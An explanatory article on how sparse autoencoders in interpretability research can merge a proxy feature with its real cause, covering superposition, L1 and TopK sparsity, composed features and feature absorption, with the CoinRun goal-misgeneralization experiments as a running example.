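# How sparse autoencoders merge a proxy with its real cause

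## Sparse autoencoders, proxies and causes

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger network as a short list of active units. Researchers use SAEs in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a network's behaviour by its internal computations. They hope each unit represents one property that a person can name, such as Arabic script or a DNA sequence. But a unit sometimes represents two properties that often occur together in the data. If one property causes an outcome and the other only accompanies that cause, researchers can't tell from the unit which one the larger network relies on.

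### Activations and features

As a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers, called its activations. A list of d numbers is a vector in a d-dimensional space. Each number is the activation of one neuron, and single neurons tend to be hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

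A common explanation is that networks store information along directions in activation space, and that these directions need not line up with neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls a representation linear if each feature has its own direction and the activation is the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by the feature's strength. The textbook example comes from word embeddings, the vectors that language models assign to words, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is roughly "queen". A network can hold more features than it has dimensions if their directions are almost perpendicular, though the features then interfere with each other a little. This is called superposition, and it works well only if few features are present at once.

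A feature is a property that the model represents, and the working assumption is that the model represents it with a direction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats this assumption as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. The survey cites the success of steering models along single directions as support, but also describes a number of representations that are nonlinear or spread over several interacting subspaces.

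### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation vector x into a list of unit activations, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild x from that list. The hidden units are its latents. The encoder gives latent i the activation

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · (x − b) + tᵢ)

where eᵢ is the latent's encoder direction, tᵢ is a number that shifts the threshold for firing, and b is an offset that all latents share. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a latent either stays silent or fires with some positive strength. The decoder then adds up one direction per latent:

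x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here dᵢ is the decoder direction, which latent i writes into the reconstruction when it fires. It can differ a good deal from eᵢ, so what makes a latent fire has to be distinguished from what it writes. In a replication published alongside the paper by Bricken and colleagues, Neel Nanda found a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between the two directions, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Nanda's explanation is that the encoder has to distinguish a feature from similar ones, while the decoder only has to reproduce it.

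Training adjusts all of these numbers to make a loss small, on average, over a large set of activations:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The squared distance between x and x̂ is the reconstruction error. The rest is the sparsity penalty, weighted by λ. An SAE usually has many more latents than x has dimensions, so many combinations of latents could rebuild the same activation, and the penalty favours those with little total activity. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons, using 8 billion activation vectors. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 16 million latents on GPT-4.

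The names for a sparse autoencoder's hidden units can mislead. Bricken and colleagues call them "features", while Gao and colleagues call them "latents". "Latents" is the safer term because it leaves open whether a given unit matches one feature of the model, several, or none.

The loss does not depend on what the larger network goes on to do with x. Because training had ignored the effects of a latent on the model's output, Bricken and colleagues could use those effects as an independent check. Some newer SAEs do include behaviour in the loss. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, adds a term that rewards latents for predicting an agent's scores for its possible actions. This is of limited help in separating a cause from its proxy, because a property that always accompanies the cause predicts the action equally well.

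### L0, L1 and TopK

The natural measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of latents active on an input. But L0 is useless as a penalty for gradient descent, the standard training method, which nudges each parameter in whichever direction lowers the loss. As Barez and colleagues explain, small nudges don't change a count, so it gives no signal about which direction to move. The usual substitute is L1, the sum of the activations, which is the penalty in the loss above.

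As a side effect, the L1 penalty makes latents activate too weakly. Suppose that x − b is a single feature of strength m, and that one latent has exactly the right decoder direction, with length 1. The loss is then (m − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = m − λ/2. The activation f is therefore too low by λ/2, or zero if m is below λ/2. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes this shrinkage, in which activations are systematically lower than the feature's true strength.

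The L1 penalty is also why SAE designers keep decoder directions at unit length. The penalty depends only on the activations f, but the reconstruction depends on f times the decoder directions d. If training could halve every activation and double the length of every decoder direction, the reconstruction would stay the same and the penalty would drop by half, with just as many latents active. Fixing the length of d at 1 prevents this.

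TopK SAEs drop the L1 penalty. The encoder computes a score for every latent, keeps the k largest and sets the others to zero, and the loss is the reconstruction error alone. The designer therefore chooses L0 directly, and activations do not shrink. Values of k between 32 and 150 are common. Batch TopK, a variant, applies the limit to a whole batch of inputs, so that some can use more than k latents and others fewer. A latent that is never among the k largest receives no training signal and "dies". Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of latents die without countermeasures, and reduced this to 7% in their largest SAE. The important difference for the merging of features is that L1 penalizes total activation, whereas TopK limits the number of active latents but not how large their activations are.

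### CoinRun

The best-known case of a proxy standing in for a cause dates from 2021 and involves CoinRun, a platform game with computer-generated levels. OpenAI had built the game to test how well game-playing agents handle levels they have never seen. The agent starts on the left and has to get past obstacles, some of which move. Its aim, according to OpenAI's *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning*, is to collect the single coin at the end of each level.

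In a June 2021 post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, Koch, Langosco and colleagues reported what happens when the coin is moved. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the full account. The researchers trained agents on 100,000 levels in which the coin was the only source of reward and always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they then put the coin in random places, the agents still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralization for cases like this, where an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but doesn't pursue the intended goal.

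An agent that simply runs right will hit some coins by accident, so any estimate of how completely the agents ignored the coin depends on what they are compared with.

- Langosco and colleagues worked out how often an agent would collect an invisible coin. Their agents missed the visible one less often than this baseline implies, so it may have had some pull.
- Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment and found that making the coin invisible left the reward almost unchanged.
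- Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, measured a success rate of 59.13% for a trained agent and 55.50% for a crude policy that only moves or jumps to the right. They put the gap down to the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

The coin had at most a small influence on the agents. Each agent had an actor, which chooses moves, and a critic, which estimates future reward, and the two followed different things. The critic's estimates rose at the end of the level whether or not a coin was visible. When the experimenters made the end wall permeable, the actor went through it all 114 times it got there, even though the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall. So the critic's estimates depended on the wall, while the actor had learned to move right. Koch and colleagues describe "move right" as a proxy in the space of actions, which corresponds to no simple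 feature of the input. The wall would presumably be easier for an SAE to capture, because it appears on the screen.

When only 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agents were far more likely to go for the coin in the test, and more randomisation increased this further. Shah and colleagues found that spreading coins evenly over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for agents to find coins anywhere.

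These figures do not carry over to other tasks. Langosco and colleagues used a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese in the top right corner. They gradually widened the region around the corner where the cheese could appear, and the agent kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studied a similar maze in which the cheese was away from the corner in only a small share of training levels. Agents trained on randomly drawn levels scored poorly when the cheese was elsewhere. Methods that showed the agent more levels with the cheese away from the corner helped in some cases.

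### Two questions

The property that determines the outcome in the world may differ from the property the model's computation uses. In CoinRun, touching the coin earns the reward and touching the wall earns nothing, so the coin is the cause and the wall, or the right-hand end, is the proxy. Reading the rules doesn't reveal which of these the model uses. Watching the agent on ordinary levels doesn't either, because an agent that seeks the coin and an agent that runs right do much the same thing there. Telling them apart required moving the coin.

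The two questions are easy to confuse because "cause" can mean either what determines the outcome or what drives the model's behaviour. A proxy does not determine the outcome, but it may well drive the model's behaviour. Shah and colleagues mention a skin-lesion classifier that was more likely to label an image malignant if a ruler appeared in it. The ruler affected the classifier, although it has no effect on the patient. In what follows, "cause" and "proxy" describe how something relates to the outcome in the world, and which of them the model uses is a separate question. If a latent contains both, switching it off may change the model's output without showing which one the model uses.

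### Three places where cause and proxy can join

A cause and its proxy can become inseparable in the model's training data, in the model's representation, or in the data researchers use to train the SAE. Distinguishing these cases matters because their remedies differ.

In CoinRun, the coin and the wall are joined in the model's training data. If the coin always lies beside the wall, the reward fits both goals, and the goal the agent learns depends on which is easier. Langosco and colleagues expect it to learn whichever proxy is simpler or gives more frequent feedback. An agent that runs for the wall could still have a good direction for coins and not use it, so the goal it learns is little evidence of what it represents.

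Merging can also happen in the model's own representation. Elhage and colleagues trained toy models to store six features in two dimensions. The features formed three pairs, whose members were always active together but with unrelated strengths. When features were rarely active, the model gave each its own direction and placed the members of a pair side by side. As features became active more often, each pair u and v gradually collapsed into the single direction (u + v)/√2, and the model discarded (u − v)/√2, which carries the difference between them. With enough dimensions, the toy models tended to keep correlated features perpendicular, and they collapsed pairs only when no better arrangement was available. An SAE that finds one direction for a collapsed pair describes the model correctly, and a better SAE would not find a second.

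The remaining possibility is that the model represents the two separately, but they always occur together in the SAE's training data. This is a real risk when researchers train an SAE on a narrow set of activations. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026), a study of success and failure in robot control, uses a TopK SAE with 2,048 latents and k = 64, trained on activations from 500 robot runs. Two properties could easily occur together in all 500 runs but not in the next one. Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion activations from 40 million passages of varied text, which gave two properties far more chances to occur separately, though it didn't guarantee that they would. They also trained SAEs on a transformer with randomised weights, and many of the resulting latents fired on a single word or word fragment. This fits the idea that an SAE can pick up the structure of the dataset rather than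 that of the model.

Fixing one of these problems does not fix the others. Suppose an agent trains on levels with coins scattered throughout and learns to head for the coin. If researchers then train an SAE only on the agent's activations near the end of ordinary levels, the coin and the wall still always appear together in the situations those activations come from.

### Notation

Let c be the direction that the model uses for the cause, and p the direction that it uses for the proxy. Both have length 1 and they are perpendicular, so c · p = 0. An activation that contains only the cause, at strength m, is mc. One that contains only the proxy is mp, and one that contains both is

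x = m(c + p)

In CoinRun, c could represent "a coin is in view" and p "the end wall is in view". A merged latent has a decoder direction that contains some of each, such as the even mixture (c + p)/√2, where dividing by √2 brings the length back to 1. This notation leaves out the offset b, noise and all other features. It also represents cause and proxy as equally strong, which they rarely are in real activations.

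Assuming that c and p have perpendicular directions makes the SAE's task easier. SAEs belong to an older family of methods called dictionary learning. As Barez and colleagues note, classical results on dictionary learning guarantee recovery of the true directions only when these overlap little. Perpendicular directions do not overlap at all, so if an SAE still merges c and p, the reason must be how often they occur together and what the training objective rewards. The assumption also excludes the collapsed pairs of Elhage and colleagues, where the model has no separate c and p for an SAE to find.

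## Proxy and cause always together

Suppose the cause and the proxy always appear together, with equal strength, in the activations an SAE trains on. Every activation then has the form m(c + p), where c and p are the directions of the cause and the proxy and m is their shared strength, so all the activations lie on one line. In CoinRun, this would mean that no activation contains a coin signal without an equally strong wall signal. The SAE has no examples that distinguish c from p, and its loss is lower if it treats them as one direction.

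### One latent costs less than two

When m = 1, x = c + p. An SAE could rebuild x with one latent along c and another along p, each with activation 1. It could instead use a single merged latent along (c + p)/√2, with activation √2.

| Solution | L0 | L1 | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latents along c and p | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| One latent along (c + p)/√2 | 1 | √2 ≈ 1.41 | 0 |

The two separate latents reconstruct x by adding two vectors that form adjacent sides of a square, while the merged latent uses a single vector along the diagonal. Both reconstructions are perfect, but merging reduces the sparsity penalty by 29%, from 2λ to √2λ.

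Compared with full-strength activations, shrinkage lowers the loss by λ²/4 for each active latent, so the separate pair gains twice as much as the merged latent. This slightly reduces the merged latent's advantage, from about 0.59λ to about 0.59λ − λ²/4, but no choice of λ gives the separate pair a lower loss. In a TopK SAE, which has no L1 penalty, the merged latent uses one of the k places and the separate pair uses two. If there are places to spare, both solutions have the same loss.

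Merging can lower the sparsity penalty even when the proxy and cause have different strengths, as long as the ratio between them is fixed. If every activation is a multiple of rc + sp, the penalty is proportional to r + s for separate latents and √(r² + s²) for a merged one, which is always less. The reduction shrinks as the strengths become more unequal, and is about 9% when the proxy is a tenth as strong as the cause.

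*Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* (2024) contains a direct check of the √2. Its SAE had to represent two perpendicular features of strength 1, one of which occurred only with the other (the setting for feature absorption). On inputs with both features, only one latent fired, with an activation of 1.42.

More latents or more training on the same data would not separate c from p. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) prove that SAEs can recover the most common features under certain conditions, one of which is that, for any two features, each sometimes occurs without the other. They point out that two features that always occur together would be impossible to disentangle. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) also assumes low co-occurrence to prove that an SAE's features are identifiable.

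When the coin and the wall always appear together, the training data determine what the merged latent writes but not what makes it fire. Encoder directions of √2c, √2p and (c + p)/√2 all give the same activation, √2m, on every training example. On an activation that contains only the coin, mc, they give √2m, 0 and m/√2 respectively. In the third case, the latent writes m(c + p)/2, which is half of the coin plus half of a wall that isn't there. Plain gradient descent would not remove this ambiguity, because it only moves the encoder along directions that occur in the training data. The part of the encoder that distinguishes c from p would keep its initial value.

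A very common pair may take two latents instead of one. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) works out the best SAE for data on a line when the penalty is small. If the data sit at their lowest value more than half the time, one latent is enough. Otherwise, the shared offset b moves to the middle of the data, and the best solution has two latents pointing in opposite directions from there. For a cause and proxy present in most inputs, these would be (c + p)/√2 and its negative, so neither latent would separate the cause from the proxy.

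### When the strengths vary independently

If the cause and the proxy still always occur together, but their strengths r and s vary independently, the activations rc + sp fill the wedge between c and p. A single merged latent can't reconstruct them all, because it writes equal amounts of both features. At best it gives each feature the average of r and s, which leaves a squared error of (r − s)²/2. For r = 1 and s = 0.5, the merged latent has a lower loss than two separate ones only if λ is above about 0.36.

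If the SAE has only two latents for this wedge, c and p are the pair of directions that reconstructs every activation exactly with the least total latent activation. Any other pair that does so must span a wider angle, which raises the total. An SAE can therefore learn the right directions when the two features vary independently in strength, even if they always occur together.

Extra latents weaken this effect. Suppose r and s take all values between 0 and 1 equally often. With latents along c and p, the average L1 is 1. Adding a third latent along (c + p)/√2 lowers it to 0.80, because that latent represents the strength the two features share, and the c or p latent represents only the difference. With a latent for every direction in the wedge, the average would be 0.77, and only one latent would be active at a time. These figures assume an encoder that always finds the activations with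 the lowest L1, which a ReLU encoder can't quite do.

Dorrell gives a general version of this argument. Whenever two latents fire on an activation, a third latent pointing straight at that activation could replace them with a lower L1. With enough latents, the best solution therefore has one latent for each direction from b that contains data. Activations of the form m(c + p) all lie in one direction, so one latent covers them. If c and p vary in strength independently, the activations lie in a continuous range of directions, and a wider SAE can keep adding latents for new mixtures of c and p until the remaining errors are too small to justify another latent.

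### Till's argument

Before this theory, Till (2024) argued in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* that the L1 penalty makes SAEs favour common combinations of features over the features themselves, and that SAEs may lose rare features as a result. Here, a composed latent is a latent that stands for a frequent combination.

Till's example has three features and an SAE with three latents. Features 1 and 2 are common and often occur together in roughly fixed proportions, while feature 3 is rare. The SAE could use its latents for feature 1 alone, feature 2 alone, and the two together, leaving none for feature 3, even though one latent per feature would be the natural result. A researcher examining this SAE would not find feature 3 and might mistake the combination for a feature of the model.

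Whether the swap lowers the average loss depends on λ and on how often the features occur. The figures here allow for shrinkage and assume that all features have strength 1 and perpendicular directions. With λ = 0.1, the composed latent lowers the loss by 0.056 each time features 1 and 2 occur together, while the lack of a latent for feature 3 raises it by 0.90 each time feature 3 occurs. So the swap lowers the average loss if the pair is more than about 16 times as common as feature 3. With λ = 0.5, the pair only has to be more than about 2.4 times as common.

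There would be no saving if all three latents fired on the combination, so the latents for features 1 and 2 must stay silent when both features are present. A reader of the post asked whether any encoder could manage this. For strengths s₁ and s₂ that are either 0 or 1, one that works is

f₁ = ReLU(s₁ − s₂), f₂ = ReLU(s₂ − s₁), f₁₂ = √2 · ReLU(s₁ + s₂ − 1)

When only feature 1 is present, only the first latent fires. When both are present, only the composed latent fires, with activation √2.

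A fourth latent would let the SAE recover feature 3 if features 1 and 2 always kept the same proportions. If the proportions vary, Till argues, the SAE may use the fourth latent for another mixture of the two. A lower λ reduces the incentive to combine features, but it also weakens the sparsity pressure that was supposed to make latents interpretable. Till doubted that there was a good value in between. *Broken Latents* (2024) later confirmed that an SAE with spare latents can learn a combination of two features even when they are independent.

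Till used the argument to reinterpret feature splitting, in which a latent in a small SAE corresponds to several more specific latents in a larger one. Bricken and colleagues had found this pattern throughout their SAEs. Their SAE with 512 latents had one for "the" in mathematical prose, while the one with 16,384 latents had one for "the" in topology and abstract algebra and another for "the" in complex analysis. Bricken and colleagues suggested that larger SAEs were approaching the model's true, very specific features. Till suggested instead that the model has one feature for "the" and others for the topics, and that larger SAEs have room for more combinations of them. If the latents for these combinations cover every context in which "the" occurs, the SAE doesn't need a latent for "the" itself.

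### An experiment with composed features

This is hard to test on a language model because nobody knows its true features. In *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) therefore used a tiny model whose features they had chosen. The features came in two pairs, like colour (red or blue) and shape (circle or square), and each input had one feature from each pair. All four combinations were equally common. The toy model, of the kind that Elhage and colleagues had studied, compressed the four features into two hidden dimensions. The researchers then trained SAEs on the hidden activations.

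The toy model stored the two features in each set as opposite directions, with the two sets at right angles, like the points of a compass. If red is east, blue west, circle north and square south, a red circle lies to the north-east. An SAE with four latents can align them with the compass points, one per feature, or with the diagonals, one per combination.

Anders and colleagues compared three conditions.

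- **Correlated strengths.** The colour and the shape in an input had the same strength, a random number between 0 and 1. Five SAEs with the same settings mostly learned off-axis directions, and only one of the five had a latent for even a single feature. Other learning rates and values of λ didn't reliably fix this.
- **Uncorrelated strengths.** The two strengths varied independently. To the researchers' surprise, the SAEs learned the diagonals more cleanly than before, at almost every setting. A few runs found single features, but other runs at the same settings had a lower loss with combinations.
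- **One-hot inputs.** In 75% of inputs only one feature was present, and the rest contained pairs with uncorrelated strengths. More SAEs found the single features, but many still didn't.

Till had proposed an extra penalty on similar decoder directions. It didn't help here, partly because the diagonals are as perpendicular to each other as the compass points are.

### The objection

Readers of the post questioned whether the SAEs had failed. One pointed out that the same plane has infinitely many pairs of perpendicular axes, and argued that nothing in the SAE's training data distinguishes the pair the researchers had in mind. This reader considered the SAEs successful because they had found four directions that describe the data well. Another reader added that the data's main axes lay at 45 degrees to the chosen features. When two features each have strength A, latents along the single features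 need a total activation of 2A, while one latent along the diagonal needs only √2A.

Anders accepted the criticism. The true features of the correlated dataset were not the ones the researchers had intended, so the SAEs trained on it were not really learning composed features. Anders also hadn't realised that the diagonals were the natural axes of the uncorrelated data. Anders came to think that two sets of this kind were not the best way to study the problem.

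Both datasets vary equally in every direction, so a search for the directions of greatest variance would not single out the diagonals as "main axes". But the L1 penalty does distinguish between the two solutions. The averages in this table are for four latents that rebuild every activation exactly, assuming the toy model stores all features at equal length.

| Condition | Average L1, single features | Average L1, diagonals | What the SAEs learned |
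|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated | 1.00 | 0.71 | mostly off-axis directions |
| Uncorrelated | 1.00 | 0.94 | almost always diagonals |
| 75% one-hot | 0.63 | 0.77 | some of each |

The objection is right about the correlated condition, because the data lie on four diagonal lines and contain nothing that identifies the compass directions.

It is weaker for the uncorrelated condition. Those data fill a square whose sides run parallel to the chosen features, so the data contain information about those features. The strengths are independent along the chosen features but not along the diagonals, and a method that looks for independent directions could use this. The SAE's loss doesn't reward independence, and it is 6% lower for the diagonals. This part of the experiment best supports Till, because the SAE lowered its loss by learning the diagonals instead of independent features that could be recovered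 from the data.

The one-hot result is poor evidence about the loss, although it sounds the most damning. The single features gave an 18% lower loss, so an SAE with four latents that settled on the diagonals had not reached the best solution. Till made a similar comment about the correlated condition, where most of the SAEs did not even align exactly with the diagonals, and suspected that training had got stuck because the model had so few dimensions.

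The small size also matters because each combination becomes rarer as the sets grow. Two sets of two features have four features and four combinations, but two sets of n have 2n features and n² combinations. Anders and colleagues expected SAEs to recover the single features when each combination is rare. They were less sure about two particular features that rarely occur without each other, such as a cause and its proxy.

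### Taking finished latents apart

In a language model, researchers can't compare latents with a known list of features, but they can check whether latents have common parts. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues did this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) by training a second SAE, which they called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of an ordinary SAE. The ordinary SAE had 49,152 latents and was trained on the language model GPT-2 Small. The meta-SAE had only 2,304 latents and used about four of them for each direction.

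One of the original latents represented Albert Einstein. The meta-SAE rebuilt its direction from parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. A latent for rugby split into parts that included sports, Ireland, and words starting with R. Some parts made less sense. For example, a latent for the Android operating system included parts for mobile phones and operating systems, but also one for Californian cities.

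Leask and colleagues tested whether such parts were meaningful in general by giving a language model descriptions of a latent's parts and asking it to pick the matching latent from five. It was right for 73% of 1,000 latents, where guessing would give 20%. But the four wrong answers were random latents, so a rough idea of the topic would often have been enough. The meta-SAE also explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. What remains of Einstein's direction beyond the listed parts could be noise, further parts, or something specific to Einstein.

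A comparison of SAEs of different sizes supported the same conclusion. Some latents in the larger SAEs had decoder directions close to those of several latents in a smaller one, as they would if a "blue square" latent had replaced separate latents for "blue" and "square". The parts the meta-SAE found also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. Leask and colleagues concluded that larger SAEs learn some new features but also more combinations of old ones, and that no single size gives the correct list of features.

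Peng and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the decoder directions in the SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger SAE. In their account, mixed latents are "molecules" that break up into "atoms" once an SAE is large enough. One latent in a small SAE fired on mathematical transformations, electrical transformers and the Transformers films, and the largest SAE had separate latents for these.

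Part of the disagreement may come from the sparsity settings. Leask and colleagues trained their GPT-2 SAEs with an L1 penalty, which favors combinations at any SAE size. Peng and colleagues set L0 directly and let their larger SAEs use more latents at once. As their SAEs grew, a latent for words beginning with "a" got worse at covering those words, then recovered. The dip disappeared when the smaller SAEs could use as many latents at once as the largest, so too tight a limit on active latents had probably caused much of the splitting.

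But the 70% figure is weak evidence about whether SAEs separate a cause from its proxy. A match required a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, and an even mixture of c and p has a similarity of 0.707 with c alone. A merged latent in a small SAE could therefore count as a match for a pure one in a larger SAE. If the cause and the proxy always occur together in the training data, SAEs of every size may contain the same merged latent, which would then look stable.

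Comparing SAEs trained on different data is more informative, because a pair that always occurs together in one dataset may occur separately in another. Peng and colleagues found that between 26% and 59% of directions had a match across such SAEs. An unmatched direction may be a mixture, but it could also represent a feature that is common in one dataset and rare in the other.

### When a combination is a legitimate unit

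A latent that combines several concepts isn't necessarily bad. In *MetaSAEs*, Levinson (2026) trains a second SAE alongside the first to discourage such combinations, but concedes that an Einstein latent "may still be a good use of a dictionary element". A text about Einstein is nearly always about a famous scientist, so a single latent that represents all of this describes most such texts correctly and briefly.

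Peng and colleagues explain the trade-off with a person who has to describe the view from a window in very few words. If trees and sidewalks always appear together, "sidewalktree" saves a word. When a tree appears without a sidewalk, the person has to say "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk", which is no shorter than having separate words for the two things. A combined unit therefore works well as long as its parts appear together in the situations being described.

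If the model itself has collapsed two features into one direction, the combination is the model's own unit. A meta-SAE can't show whether this has happened, because its only input is decoder directions. It can show that the direction for Einstein resembles a sum of other directions, but not whether later layers use those parts separately.

The merged latent, "coin next to a wall", is a legitimate unit only for describing ordinary levels, where the coin is always next to a wall. To predict what the agent will do when the coin is somewhere else, researchers need a description that represents the coin and the wall separately.

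## One occurs only with the other: feature absorption

If a coin and a wall always appear together, an SAE has no data to separate them. Suppose instead that the end wall always appears with a coin, but coins also appear without the wall. The activations then contain enough information for an SAE to recover both directions, with one latent for the coin and another for the wall. But its loss is lower if the wall latent writes both directions and the coin latent is inactive whenever the wall is in view.

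Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named feature absorption in *A is for Absorption*. It affects pairs of features in which the child occurs only with the parent, but the parent can occur without the child. Their main example comes from spelling. The word "short" starts with S, so "short" is a child of "starts with S". An SAE with a separate latent for each feature would have to activate both on every "short". If the "short" latent also writes the "starts with S" direction, the "starts with S" latent can stay inactive on that word. The reconstruction is just as good, and the sparsity penalty is lower.

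Chanin and colleagues treat absorption as a harmful form of feature splitting. Ordinary splitting can be harmless. In one SAE, they found separate latents for words starting with capital L and lower-case l. Both are easy to label, and together they cover the letter. After absorption, the "starts with S" latent still looks like a detector for S, but it has exceptions that aren't in its label.

### A toy model with four features

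Chanin and colleagues reproduced absorption in a toy model with four features, each with a strength of exactly 1 and perpendicular to the others in a 50-dimensional space. Feature 0 occurred in 25% of activations and the others in 5% each. The SAE had four latents and was trained with an L1 penalty on 100 million activations. When the features occurred independently, it recovered them perfectly, with one latent per feature.

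The researchers then made a single change, so that feature 1 occurred only when feature 0 was also present. It still occurred in 5% of activations. The SAE now learned the following latents.

| Latent | Fires on | Writes |
|---|---|---|
| Latent 0 | feature 0 without feature 1 | feature 0 |
| Latent 1 | feature 1 | feature 0 + feature 1 |
| The other two | one independent feature each | that feature |

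Latent 0's decoder direction contains only feature 0, so checking that direction would not reveal a problem. But its encoder has a negative component along feature 1, which stops the latent from activating when feature 1 is present. At these rates, 20% of the activations with feature 0 also contain feature 1, so latent 0 misses those occurrences of the feature it seems to detect.

*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) shows the same thing in a larger toy hierarchy with several parents and children. In an ordinary SAE, a parent's latent did not fire when its children's latents did, and the children's decoder directions closely resembled the parent's.

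A feature strength of exactly 1 is unrealistic, so Chanin and colleagues also let the strength of feature 0 vary slightly. Latent 0 then fired weakly in some cases where both features were active, which they call partial absorption.

| Feature 0 | Feature 1 | Parent latent | Child latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | absent | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

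The child latent's fixed decoder direction explains these numbers. If that direction has length 1 and an activation of 1.27 writes feature 1 at full strength, the same activation also writes feature 0 at a strength of about 0.78. The child latent can't adjust this amount separately, so the parent latent adds what is missing, which is 0.22 when feature 0 has strength 1 and 0.12 when it has strength 0.9. At 0.75 nothing is missing, so the parent latent doesn't activate.

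### Why absorption lowers the loss

Chanin and colleagues also give a proof for a family of SAEs without offsets, in which a number δ sets the degree of absorption from 0 (none) to 1 (full). Here the cause is the parent and the proxy is the child, with perpendicular directions c and p of length 1.

| Latent | Encoder direction | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| Cause latent | c − δp | c |
| Proxy latent | p | p + δc |

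Only two kinds of activation matter, because the proxy never occurs alone.

- **Cause alone, x = c.** The cause latent fires at (c − δp) · c = 1 and the proxy latent at p · c = 0. The reconstruction is c.
- **Both, x = c + p.** The cause latent fires at 1 − δ and the proxy latent at 1. The reconstruction is (1 − δ)c + (p + δc) = c + p.

The reconstruction is therefore perfect for every δ. Let P₁₀ be the share of activations that contain the cause alone, and P₁₁ the share that contain both. The average total activation of the two latents is

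P₁₁(2 − δ) + P₁₀

which falls as δ rises, as long as the two features sometimes occur together. Since the reconstruction error is zero throughout, nothing offsets this saving, and any positive λ favours full absorption. The toy model's λ was only 0.00003.

However, the proof overstates the saving for an SAE whose decoder directions have a fixed length. The proxy latent's decoder direction, p + δc, has length √(1 + δ²), so it grows from 1 to √2 as absorption increases. With the usual length of 1, the proxy latent has to fire at √(1 + δ²) to write the same thing, and the L1 cost of a joint activation is

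1 − δ + √(1 + δ²)

| δ | Cost of a joint activation in the proof | Cost with unit-length decoder directions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.62 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.41 |

The L1 of a joint activation therefore falls from 2 to √2, a reduction of 0.59 instead of the 1 given by the proof's formula. This is consistent with the activation of 1.42 in *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*. The proof's conclusion still holds, because √(1 + δ²) grows more slowly than δ, so the L1 keeps falling as δ rises to 1. At the toy model's firing rates, full absorption lowers the average L1 of the two latents from 0.30 to 0.27, whereas the proof's formula gives 0.25.

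Absorption does reduce the number of active latents from 2 to 1, whatever the length of the decoder directions. This matters for TopK SAEs, which limit that number. Chanin and colleagues trained a Batch TopK SAE with k = 2 on a toy model with 12 features, one of which occurred only with another, and again found clear absorption. At the firing rates they used, an activation contained 2.14 features on average, slightly more than the SAE could represent with one latent per feature. Absorption reduces the average number of latents needed from 2.14 to 1.90, which leaves room for other features and lowers the reconstruction error.

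The proof compares only SAEs of one form, so it doesn't show that training will find absorption. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) shows that hierarchies of concepts produce absorption patterns that are partial minima, meaning that changing the encoder alone or the decoder alone can't lower the loss. Training could therefore get stuck in absorption even where a better solution exists. The analysis assumes that features are rarely active.

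### More latents don't help

Making an SAE wider does not create an incentive to undo absorption. All the activations in the proof point along either c or c + p, and the absorbed solution has one latent for each of these directions. These two latents give the lowest L1 for an exact reconstruction at any width.

Dorrell derives a more general rule for SAEs with an L1 penalty. At an optimum, if one latent fires only when another does, the two have the same direction. Latents for "dog" and "labrador" with different directions would break this rule, since every labrador is a dog. Absorption satisfies the rule by turning the "dog" latent into one for dogs other than labradors, so the two latents never fire together.

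Dorrell tested the rule on an SAE for GPT-2 Small and found no violations among 14 million pairs of latents when the text resembled the SAE's training data. Violations appeared on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. On French text, for example, a latent for French loan words fired every time a certain grammatical latent did.

When every wall has a coin beside it, absorption produces a "coin" latent and a "wall" latent that never fire together. Researchers therefore can't infer from this lack of overlap alone that the coin and the wall occur in different situations.

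### Which one occurs only with the other

The usual examples of absorption involve categories, such as labradors and dogs, but the argument depends only on which features occur together. An end wall isn't a kind of coin, but if it never appears without the coin in the SAE's training data, it counts as a child of the coin. If instead every coin lies beside an end wall but some end walls have no coin, the coin is the child.

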